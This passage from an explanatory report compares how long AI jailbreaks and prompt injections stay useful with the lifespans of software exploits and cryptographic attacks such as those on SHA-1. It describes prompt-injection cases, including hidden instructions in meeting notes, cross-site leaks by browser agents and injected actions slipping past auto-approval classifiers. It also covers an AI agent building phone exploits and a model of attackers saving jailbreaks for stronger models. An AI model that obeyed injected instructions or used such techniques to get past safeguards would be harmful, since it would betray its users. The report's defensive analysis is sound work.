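Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name, but an attacker may have edited them. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

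1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program one line at a time.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a second model, which cannot use any tools. This model returns the address to the interpreter, and the planning model never sees the notes.
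4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it. Anything the program derives from that data keeps the labels.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the developer has written. One rule might allow the assistant to send a document only to people who already have access to it. If an action breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

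An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step, such as deleting files, because the plan already exists when the second model reads the notes. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels are meant to catch this, since the attacker has no permission to read the document.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated assistant tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL therefore lost about one in twelve of the tasks the assistant could otherwise have done, a much smaller loss than with the PIGuard filter, which nearly halved task completion on Gemini. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system, which makes it slower and more expensive.

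CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. Someone has to write those rules, and a rule that is too loose may permit a harmful action. A hidden instruction can still distort a summary, because the second model has to read the attacker's text to write it. CaMeL is also poorly suited to requests such as "do what this email asks", where the assistant can't plan before reading the untrusted text.

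### Limits in the products of 2026

Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which also tracks where data comes from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists FIDES alongside Microsoft's other defences, such as filters and labels around untrusted text.

Browser agents are harder to restrict in this way because people want them to work on almost any website. Anthropic's 2025 pilot let users choose which sites Claude could visit and blocked some categories, such as financial services. Claude also asked for confirmation before making purchases. OpenAI's Atlas has a "Watch Mode" to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites.

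An agent can also undermine existing browser protections. Since 1995 browsers have used the same-origin policy, a rule that generally stops one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent working across several sites can carry data between them. University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026 and found that in four, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

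By September 2026 auto mode was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Auto mode limits actions, as CaMeL does, and interrupts the user less often. But it uses a classifier to decide which actions to block, so it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not. According to Anthropic's safety advice for Claude in Chrome, the side panel for its Cowork product now automatically approves actions by default if a check rates them as lower-risk. If the check wrongly approves an injected action, the agent carries it out without asking the user.

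## Software flaws after disclosure: patches, late updates and exploits

Companies that patch a prompt injection usually stop one attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Makers of ordinary software can often fix the weakness, but then they have to wait for users to install the patch. Security researchers have studied both how software makers release patches and how users install them since the 1990s, so they know much more about how long a published software attack stays useful than about how long a jailbreak does.

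### From the flaw to the last unpatched machine

In the mid-1990s, two popular web servers came with phf, a script that let visitors look up names and telephone numbers. The script removed characters that could add a second command from what a visitor typed, then used the rest in a command that the server ran. It failed to remove one of these characters, so an attacker could run their own commands, usually with full control of the machine.

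Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, divide the life of such a flaw into seven stages:

1. **Birth:** the flawed software goes into use.
2. **Discovery:** someone notices that the flaw threatens security.
3. **Disclosure:** the finder tells other people, perhaps only the vendor.
4. **Correction:** the vendor releases a patch or a change of settings that removes the flaw.
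5. **Publicity:** news of the flaw spreads widely.
6. **Scripting:** someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can use it.
7. **Death:** so few vulnerable machines remain that the flaw no longer matters.

The first three stages always come in this order, but correction, publicity and scripting can come in any order. A flaw can take years to reach the death stage, because administrators never patch every machine and attackers sometimes return to it after losing interest.

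A flaw is a "zero-day" while its vendor does not know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. Some researchers use the term more loosely for any flaw that is not yet public or has no patch. An "n-day" is a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere. Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure* quotes a definition of the dangerous period that covers both kinds of flaw, because the period lasts until a patch exists and someone has installed it.

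People have reasons to delay installing patches. Careful organisations test a patch first, in case it breaks something. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites earlier research which found that over 10% of security patches had bugs of their own and that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update systems. Some products also get few updates. RAND, the American research institute, found that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems.

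### Break-ins long after the patch

Arbaugh and colleagues studied attacks reported between 1996 and 1999 to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security team at Carnegie Mellon University. They picked the three flaws with the most incidents and counted only clear break-ins.

| Flawed program | Disclosure | First known attack script | How long break-ins continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf | February 1996 | June 1996 | Until November 1998 |
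| IMAP, a mail server (first of two flaws) | March 1997 | May 1997 | A year or more |
| BIND, which translates internet names into addresses | April 1998 | About two months later | About six months |

Patches came out with the disclosure or soon after, and at least a month before victims reported break-ins. For phf, break-ins did not rise much until August 1996, six months after administrators could have fixed the flaw. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that timely patching would have prevented almost all the reported break-ins. BIND did better than the other two, probably because it was part of the internet's infrastructure and its administrators paid more attention.

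They also concluded that scripting, more than disclosure, sets off widespread attacks. Disclosure still contributes, since someone has to learn of a flaw before writing a script for it. With jailbreaks, there is often no delay between disclosure and scripting, because a posted prompt needs no script.

The three flaws were the most heavily exploited on record, so most others were probably exploited for less time. Reporting was also voluntary, and victims may have become bored with an old attack and stopped reporting it before attackers stopped using it. Exploitation would then appear to end earlier than it did.

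### Attacks that began before disclosure

CERT/CC's records depend on someone noticing a break-in. Bilge and Dumitras looked for attacks that nobody had noticed, using records of the program files that users had downloaded on 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. The records included files whether or not anyone knew they were malicious. Once a flaw became public, Symantec could identify files that exploited it. The researchers then searched the old records for the first appearance of those files.

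The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Eleven were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before the flaw became public, with an average of 312 days and a median of about eight months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study.

After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This strongly supports the view that publication helps attackers at first, but the researchers counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards. This change in method could explain some of the increase, though probably not a rise of several orders of magnitude. The number of different malicious files exploiting each flaw also rose at least 183-fold, which suggests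 that other criminals had begun to reuse the attacks.

The method missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had identified in the same period. Some of the missed attacks came through websites, which the records did not cover, and others used files that changed with every copy. The durations are also minimums. The first trace of the longest attack dates from February 2008, the month the download records began, so that attack may have started earlier.

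Bilge and Dumitras considered calculating a half-life for the attacks but decided it would be meaningless. When their study ended, 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to these flaws were still detecting attacks, so four years of data were not enough to show how most of the attacks ended.

### How long an exploit stays secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used a longer record, a private research group's data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The group had supplied exploits to governments, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*.

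Ablon and Bogart measured how long it took for a flaw to become public after the group discovered it. Using survival analysis, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

If exploits become public at a constant rate, the average life gives the half-life:

half-life = average life × ln 2 = 6.9 × 0.693 ≈ 4.8 years

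At that rate, a quarter of the exploits would be public after 2.0 years and three quarters after 9.6 years. The 9.6-year figure almost matches the data, but the 2.0-year figure is somewhat too long, so more exploits became public early on than a constant rate would predict. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

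This half-life measures how long the flaw stays secret. An exploit can keep working on unpatched machines for years after the flaw becomes public. It can also stop working on new versions of a program while the flaw is still secret, if a developer rewrites the flawed code without realising it was a security risk. Ablon and Bogart compare such exploits to zombies because they still work on old versions.

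Secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the group's flaws within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year and 40% over the whole 14 years. They could not see what other private groups had found, so the true rates are probably higher.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap, with an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the rediscoveries for these two products came within a month of the original disclosure. That implies a rediscovery rate of at least 6.5% within a month for Chrome, far above the 0.87% that Ablon and Bogart found over 90 days. These figures are revised; Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in the version they had published earlier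 that month.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different groups of researchers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws than public bug hunters do, and use different techniques. Two people looking for flaws in the same browser are more likely to find the same flaw.

### Telling the vendor first

The US Defense Department set up CERT/CC in 1988, after a worm spread across the early internet. Security specialists have argued about publishing flaws since CERT/CC issued its first advisory. Opponents said publication would help intruders. Supporters replied that intruders already knew about the flaws but administrators did not. Many supporters posted full details to a mailing list called Bugtraq, where the finder of the phf flaw announced it in 1996.

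CERT/CC preferred that the finder tell only a few people, the vendor fix the flaw, and users then learn about the patch from a public advisory. Ideally, nobody would write an attack script. Arbaugh and colleagues rarely saw a case follow this sequence.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two camps. The finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. By 2017 the usual deadline was 90 days, according to CyberScoop. Without a deadline, a vendor could leave its customers exposed indefinitely, but if the patch is late, the finder has to choose between publishing before it is ready and granting more time. Microsoft took about four months to patch EchoLeak, and Aim Labs published only afterwards.

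The rediscovery rates help to show the risk of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days. Ablon and Bogart's figures suggest that the risk is small, because someone else's work would make fewer than one flaw in a hundred public in that time. The figures for Chrome suggest a greater risk, since a second person would find at least one flaw in sixteen within the first month alone, and that person might be an attacker.

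Many developers can meet a 90-day deadline. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) matched publicly catalogued flaws in about 9,800 software projects with the code changes that mentioned them, using data up to 2022. The median repair took 34 days, and a flaw had a 20% chance of still being open after 150 days. In projects with more than 1,000 contributors, the median was 68 days. In about 22,800 of 62,800 cases, developers finished the repair before the flaw's details were public.

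These times are probably too short, because Przymus and colleagues left out repairs made more than a year after publication. They also missed repairs whose developers didn't cite the flaw's catalogue number.

Some supporters of disclosure also argue that embarrassment makes vendors write more secure software. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* objects that no good empirical data show this. Publicity could still make vendors fix a particular flaw sooner, and recent data from Android phones give this weaker claim a little support.

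### Repaired Linux flaws that still worked on Android phones

Android uses a modified version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When Linux developers fix a flaw, Google has to add the fix to its own versions of the kernel and then to the software that each phone receives. Meanwhile, anyone can read the original fix, which shows where the flaw is.

Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, tested whether an AI agent could exploit flaws during this delay. They started with 10,301 Linux flaws catalogued between January 2024 and September 2026, then removed those that probably did not matter on Android or that an ordinary app could not reach, which left 152. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, received the public patch for each flaw but no example of an attack. It triggered 38 of the flaws from an ordinary app on a virtual phone and turned 17 of them into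 exploits that took full control of the phone.

A separate program checked each exploit by installing the agent's app on a fresh virtual phone and testing whether the app could read a protected secret. The successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and $321 in model costs. Including screening and failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per working exploit. Human developers in Ablon and Bogart's data took a median of 22 days to build an exploit after finding a flaw, but they worked on different flaws and many kinds of software.

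The researchers then had the agent adapt nine of the exploits to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, on which they had installed older software. The agent succeeded in 12 of 14 attempts. They also traced how long the Linux fixes took to reach Android. Each case below is one flaw in one kernel version or phone model.

| Where the repair had to arrive | Cases | Median time since the Linux repair |
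|---|---|---|
| Google's monthly Android kernel versions, patched | 201 | 21.5 days |
| Pixel 9 and 10 software, patched | 8 | 181 days |
| Pixel 9 and 10 software, still unpatched | 9 | At least 154 days |

Most of the delay on Pixel phones therefore came after Google had repaired some version of its kernel. Each phone follows one dated version, which receives only selected repairs. In four of the eight patched cases, the repair arrived only when Google moved the phone to another version. Google may not have known that some of these repairs were urgent, since only three of the 17 exploited flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins.

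Phones received fixes for three well-publicised flaws a median of 96 days after the fixes were available in a suitable Android kernel, compared with 161 days for the other five flaws. This is consistent with publicity speeding up patches, but eight cases are too few to establish it. Another flaw was still unpatched on Pixel phones 44 days after someone had published an exploit demonstrated on a Pixel 10 Pro.

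The 181-day figure is based on the same eight cases, which cover two phone models from one company and only flaws that the agent could exploit. The count ends when Google releases the software, so it excludes the time owners take to install it. The exploits also work only if a malicious app is already on the phone, so most attackers would first have to get one installed.

On the other hand, Shehada and Qian probably underestimated how many of the flaws were exploitable, because they stopped each attempt once it had cost $1,250, and 16 of the 21 failed attempts reached that limit.

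### An AI attacker and an AI defender in 117 rounds

Delivering patches faster helps only if the patches work. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair and attack five programs with flaws whose solutions were not public. In one experiment, a defending agent changed the code, and an attacking agent read the change and tried to defeat it. Both agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted a change.

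The 98% figure includes wins where the defender's repair failed to build or broke the program's normal functions, so it does not measure how often the attacker got past a working patch. The researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to establish what had happened to the patch. In at least one, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, and the attacker later got past it.

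The rounds were also not independent, because the agents kept the same software and conversation from one round to the next. One mistake about a flaw could therefore make a defender lose repeatedly. A single program accounted for 49 of the 117 rounds and both of the defender's wins.

Another result better shows how often repairs are incomplete. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods between code changes in which the defender had stopped the original exploit. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit still worked. In some of these periods the defender hadn't finished the patch, so the share for finished patches could be lower.

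Agents did much better when they only had to stop a known attack. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 produced a working exploit for 201 and a repair that stopped the test attack for 178. The older GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws (175) than it exploited (161). As with language-model defences, the results looked best when nobody adapted the attack to the patch.

### How patched models differ from patched software

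A software patch usually removes a specific fault. The phf script failed to filter one character, and once a server filtered it, rewording the attack did not help. Some patches miss part of the fault, as many of the AI defenders' patches did, but a developer can find and fix the rest. Retraining a filter moves the boundary between the requests it allows and those it blocks, because there is no single faulty line to correct. An attacker can then look for another harmful request that the filter allows.

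Fixes are much easier to deliver for a hosted model, because users can't keep using an old version unless its maker leaves it available, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

An attack's remaining success rate depends on both delivery and the quality of the patch. Let u be the share of copies in use that are still unpatched, s₀ the attack's success rate on those copies and s₁ its success rate on patched ones, after the attacker has adapted it. The overall success rate is then

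u × s₀ + (1 − u) × s₁

The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that the attack originally succeeded 80% of the time everywhere.

| Target | Unpatched copies (u) | Success on patched copies (s₁) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 30% | 0% | 24% |
| Hosted model | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Open-weight model | 70% | 40% | 68% |

If software users keep updating until only 5% of copies are unpatched, the overall rate falls to 4% without any further work by the vendor. The rate for the hosted model stays at 40% until its maker patches it again, which it can do the next day. The open-weight model has both problems, because many people keep the old copy and those who download the corrected one still get a model that a reworded attack can beat.

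The formula gives an average over all copies, but an attacker who can choose which copy to attack does better than that average. Someone who wants to jailbreak an open-weight model can run the old version, which puts the success rate back at 80%. In a prompt injection, the victim, or a company serving the victim, chooses which version to run, so updating an open-weight model can still protect people.

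Attackers can also learn more from some patches than from others. Shehada and Qian's agent could read the Linux repairs, but the maker of a hosted model can change a filter without publishing the new version, so attackers have to probe the filter with queries.

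## Cryptographic attacks: improved after publication until the algorithm is replaced

Cryptographers usually can't fix an algorithm the way a software maker corrects one faulty line of code, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to follow exactly the same steps. An attack on a published algorithm therefore keeps working, and tends to need less computation over time, until people stop using the algorithm. That can take a long time, as it did with SHA-1, which helped secure websites and software for two decades.

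### Hash functions and collisions

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-1, which NIST adopted in 1995, produces 160 bits (ones and zeros). The same message always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a very different one.

Someone who digitally signs a contract signs its hash, so the signature is also valid for any other document with the same hash. Two different messages with the same hash are called a collision. An attacker who has a collision between a harmless document and another one can ask someone to sign the harmless document, then attach the signature to the other.

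Collisions must exist, because there are more possible messages than hashes. Anyone could find one eventually by hashing messages at random and comparing the results. This takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for a hash of n bits, which for SHA-1 is 2^80, or a million billion billion. Cryptographers consider a hash function's resistance to collisions broken once someone describes a faster method, even if that method still takes too much computation for anyone to run.

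### Why nobody can patch SHA-1

SHA-1 is a repaired version of SHA-0. The only difference is that SHA-1 rotates some of the bits by one place while it prepares the message. Leurent and Peyrin (2020) report in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* that this change stopped the early attacks that broke SHA-0. But the two algorithms give different hashes for the same file, so people who wanted the repair had to switch algorithms.

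Developers can still add protection around SHA-1. One software library detects files made with known collision attacks, even when given only one of the two files, and it also detected the attack that Leurent and Peyrin developed later. Companies that issue website certificates can put an unpredictable serial number near the start of each certificate, so an attacker cannot know in advance exactly what the company will sign. These measures resemble the filters and product limits around a language model. They leave SHA-1 itself as weak as before, and Leurent and Peyrin call the library a stopgap.

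### Fifteen years of cheaper collisions

In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang published the first attack on SHA-1 that was faster than random search. They worked out how small differences between two messages pass through SHA-1's 80 steps, and chose differences that would cancel out by the end. The attack needed about 2^69 SHA-1 computations, still far too many to carry out.

Other researchers practised on versions of SHA-1 with fewer steps and improved the method. By 2013 Marc Stevens had reduced the estimate to 2^61. He and colleagues at CWI, a Dutch research institute, and Google then found an actual collision. *Finding collisions for SHA-1* (Karpman, 2018) dates it to 15 January 2017 and lists it as the first, with the qualifier "(public?)". The team had spent two years developing the technique, according to The Register's *'First ever' SHA-1 hash collision calculated* (2017).

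*The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) put the work of finding a collision at 2^63.1 computations, equivalent to about 6,500 years on one ordinary processor and 100 years on one graphics processor. This was about four times the 2013 estimate, partly because graphics processors run the attack less efficiently. The attack was still more than 100,000 times faster than random search.

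The table shows how much each improvement reduced the work. Dividing powers of two means subtracting the exponents, so going from 2^80 to 2^69 cuts the work by a factor of 2^11, or 2,048.

| Improvement | Work before | Work after | Factor gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's team, 2005, compared with random search | 2^80 | 2^69 | 2,048 |
| Stevens, 2013 | 2^69 | 2^61 | 256 |
| Leurent and Peyrin, 2020 | 2^64.7 | 2^61.2 | 11 |

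The last row starts from a higher number because it measures the work on a particular graphics processor, on which the 2013 attack takes the equivalent of 2^64.7 computations. The three gains multiply to about six million.

Hardware also became cheaper. In 2012 the security expert Bruce Schneier estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Leurent and Peyrin put the cost at $11,000 on rented gaming hardware. Wang's original method would work as well on SHA-1 today as in 2005 and cost less to run, whereas old jailbreaks usually do worse on newer models.

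### From a collision to a forged identity

The 2017 attack required both messages to begin with the same text and gave the attacker little control over the part where they differed. Stevens and colleagues worked around these limits for PDF files by exploiting details of the image format, and produced two documents with the same hash that showed different pictures.

A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous. The attacker chooses two different texts and calculates an ending for each that makes the hashes match. The estimated work for SHA-1 fell from 2^77.1 in 2013 to 2^67.1 in 2019, a factor of about a thousand. Leurent and Peyrin reduced it by a further factor of 13, to 2^63.4, and then carried out the attack. They paid $75,000 to rent 900 graphics processors for two months and estimated that repeating the attack would cost $45,000.

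They used it on PGP, a system in which people sign each other's encryption keys to confirm who owns them. They made one key with the attacker's name and photograph and another with a victim's name. Anyone who checked the attacker's identity and signed the first key would unknowingly have produced a signature that was also valid for the second. The attacker could then sign documents as the victim.

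Neither attack makes every use of SHA-1 unsafe. In a collision attack, the attacker has to create both messages, so the attack does not produce a match for a file someone else has already made. Leurent and Peyrin say that their attack does not threaten HMAC-SHA-1, which uses a secret key to check that nobody has altered a message.

### How long the withdrawal took

NIST discouraged the use of SHA-1 years before anyone found a collision. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on rules, later did the same.

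| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 |
| End of 2013 | NIST forbids it for digital signatures |
| October 2014 | The CA/Browser Forum decides to phase it out, with 2016 as the cut-off for new certificates |
| January to May 2017 | Chrome, then Firefox, then Microsoft's browsers stop accepting SHA-1 certificates from public issuers |
| November 2019 | GnuPG, a widely used version of PGP, starts rejecting recent SHA-1 identity signatures |
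| December 2022 | NIST sets the end of 2030 as the deadline for retiring SHA-1 completely |

Browsers took about twelve years to drop SHA-1 after the theoretical attack, and its full retirement will have taken twenty-five. Stevens and colleagues blame the delay largely on the belief that a real collision was impractical. Leurent and Peyrin add that replacing an algorithm is expensive and that ordinary collisions are hard to turn into useful attacks.

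Better attacks sped up the withdrawal of SHA-1. In 2015 researchers broke its central component and estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, far less than Schneier's estimate for that year. The CA/Browser Forum almost immediately dropped a proposal to let companies keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for longer. GnuPG's developers changed their software less than two months after Leurent and Peyrin told them that the chosen-prefix attack had worked.

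Many systems were slower to replace SHA-1. In early 2020, about 17% of servers using SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, still used it to sign the start of a connection, as did 3% of the million most popular websites for their encrypted connections. To exploit those signatures, an attacker would have had to produce a collision within seconds or minutes, which nobody could do.

These shares understate the number of systems at risk. If two computers prefer a newer algorithm but still accept SHA-1, someone who controls the connection between them may be able to make them use SHA-1. An old algorithm can therefore remain dangerous until developers remove it, even if hardly anyone chooses it.

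### MD5 and the Flame malware

The designers of SHA-1 drew on MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s. Researchers soon found weaknesses in MD5's core, but software companies used it widely for more than a decade. In 2004 Wang's team published actual MD5 collisions.

In 2007 Stevens and two colleagues published a chosen-prefix attack on MD5, and in 2008 a larger team used this kind of attack to forge a website security certificate. Browsers trust a website's certificate if a recognised authority has signed it. The researchers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash and had an authority sign the ordinary one. The signature was also valid for the other certificate, which made its holder an authority. With it, the researchers could have issued certificates that browsers would trust for any website.

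Four years later, some software still relied on MD5 signatures. In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers in the Middle East. Stevens and colleagues link it to governments. Flame carried a forged signature that let it pass as a Windows update. Analysis of the signature showed that Flame's makers had used an unpublished chosen-prefix attack on MD5.

Flame's makers may have learned from the published attacks or developed their own independently. Either way, software companies had had eight years' warning from the 2004 collisions. Keeping the collisions secret would have removed that warning and might not have stopped an attacker with a government's resources.

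### Kerckhoffs's principle and open attack

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it cannot replace all its cipher equipment each time the enemy captures a machine. Hash functions such as SHA-1 have no key, and everyone who checks a hash has to know the algorithm.

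Kerckhoffs's principle is about designs and doesn't require attackers to publish what they find. The case for publishing attacks as well is that nobody has proved the common ciphers and hash functions secure, so people have to judge an algorithm by how well it has resisted experts who tried to break it. They can do that only if the experts report their results. NIST chose SHA-3, one of SHA-1's successors, through a public competition from 2007 to 2012 in which teams attacked each other's designs.

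This evidence takes years to build up and is never conclusive. SHA-2 has been public since the early 2000s and cryptographers still believe it is secure. Most of the published machine-learning defences that researchers chose to attack failed much sooner. But a long record of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security if attackers gain a much better tool, or if some have already succeeded in secret.

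### What the designers of DES kept secret

Secrecy seems to have worked, at least for a while, for the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM designed the cipher with advice from the NSA, which also breaks codes, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The algorithm was public, but IBM did not fully explain how it had chosen the tables that scramble the data. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

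Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses many pairs of messages that differ in specific ways, gets them encrypted, and works out the key from the differences in the results. The method broke several ciphers but was of little practical use against DES, where it needed about 2^47 chosen messages.

Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained the reason in 1994. The team knew about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept this secret because the method worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had published it.

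The secret lasted about sixteen years, during which DES users were protected but other designers were not. In 1987 the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, apparently without knowing about differential cryptanalysis, and Biham and Shamir broke it easily. Researchers later attacked SHA-0 and SHA-1 using the same general idea of following small differences through an algorithm.

DES eventually failed because its key had only 56 bits, a weakness that was public from the start. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

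### The dispute of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

The statement does not name the affected algorithms, but it says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, the affected algorithms may be roughly where SHA-1 was in 2005, when a better attack was known but nobody could yet carry it out.

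All sides agree that users should switch to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch faster. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. But switching cannot protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied, because a spy agency can store them until it can read them.

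The disagreement is over whether the research should continue in the meantime. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such work at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports the request, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

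The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption.

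Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that people who find a dangerous weakness should coordinate with governments before disclosing it. But she argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography.

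Her distinction between delaying publication and delaying research helps separate the NSA's proposals. Giving the agency a first look at findings could fit the coordination she supports, depending on how long it could hold them back. A pause, or a rule excluding most foreign cryptographers, would slow the research itself. Geo News quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian making a similar objection: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

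The discoveries support this objection. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so another group with similar models could probably find some too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause would have cut the American lead by about two thirds.

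DES is a weak precedent for secrecy here. IBM had protected its cipher before anyone used it, so its silence did not leave DES users exposed. The 2026 weaknesses are in systems already in use, and their owners cannot tell from the joint statement which ones to replace first. But publishing the methods immediately would help attackers while most users were still switching. A reasonable compromise would be to name the affected algorithms early and publish the methods later, although attackers would then also know where to look.

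### How breaking an algorithm differs from jailbreaking a model

Cryptographers can say exactly what it means to break a hash function, and anyone can check a claimed collision by hashing the two files. They can also measure progress before an attack is practical, as they did when the estimated work to find a SHA-1 collision fell from 2^80 to 2^69 operations. Researchers who study jailbreaks first have to decide what counts as a harmful answer and how often an attack must work. They also have no baseline like 2^80 for how much work it should take to break a sound model.

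This precision is available only when researchers publish their results. Anthropic and OpenAI reported "weaknesses" without saying how much work an attack would take, so outsiders cannot judge how urgent the problem is.

Cryptographers can also add a large safety margin with little extra computation. Lengthening a hash from 160 to 256 bits raises the work of a random search for collisions from 2^80 to 2^128, a factor of about 280 trillion. Making a safety classifier stricter brings no comparable gain and blocks more harmless requests.

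SHA-1 users also had a replacement, because NIST had already standardised SHA-2 when Wang's team published its attack. The delay came about because switching was difficult. Like SHA-1, copies of an open-weight model stay the same while attackers improve their methods, but the model's users have no agreed replacement that does the same job and resists the known kinds of attack.

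## Attacks that their finders hold back: private reports, secrecy and saving for later

Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about their cryptographic findings and kept the methods to themselves. Someone who finds a jailbreak has a similar choice and can publish it, report it to the model's maker, sell it or save it for their own use. Jailbreaks that people keep private are missing from most public evidence about how well models resist attack.

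### The jailbreak Pliny withheld in July 2026

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, the researcher who had claimed to bypass Fable 5 within 48 hours of its launch, announced a jailbreak said to work on all the leading models. Pliny withheld it for a disclosure period and said they feared more model bans. US export controls had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June.

The only evidence that it worked on every leading model is Pliny's own statement. Anthropic had disputed the June claim, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Days after the July announcement, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result doesn't refute Pliny's claim, because FAR.AI tried only combinations of published techniques, and the UK AI Security Institute's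 experts had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of their tests.

A finder can prove part of such a claim without revealing the jailbreak. If Pliny had published a hash of the text in July, anyone could later have checked that the text existed by then. Someone else would still have to test in private whether the jailbreak worked.

### When an attacker gains by waiting

A malicious finder may keep a jailbreak secret to use it on a better model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, published in July 2026, sets out a simple model of this choice. The longer the attacker waits, the more likely the jailbreak is to have stopped working. But if it still works, it gives access to a more capable model, which can do more harm.

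Let D be the number of months the attacker waits, h the half-life of the jailbreak, and T the time in which the capability of models doubles. The chance that the jailbreak survives the wait is 2^(−D/h). The essay assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, compared with using the jailbreak today, is then

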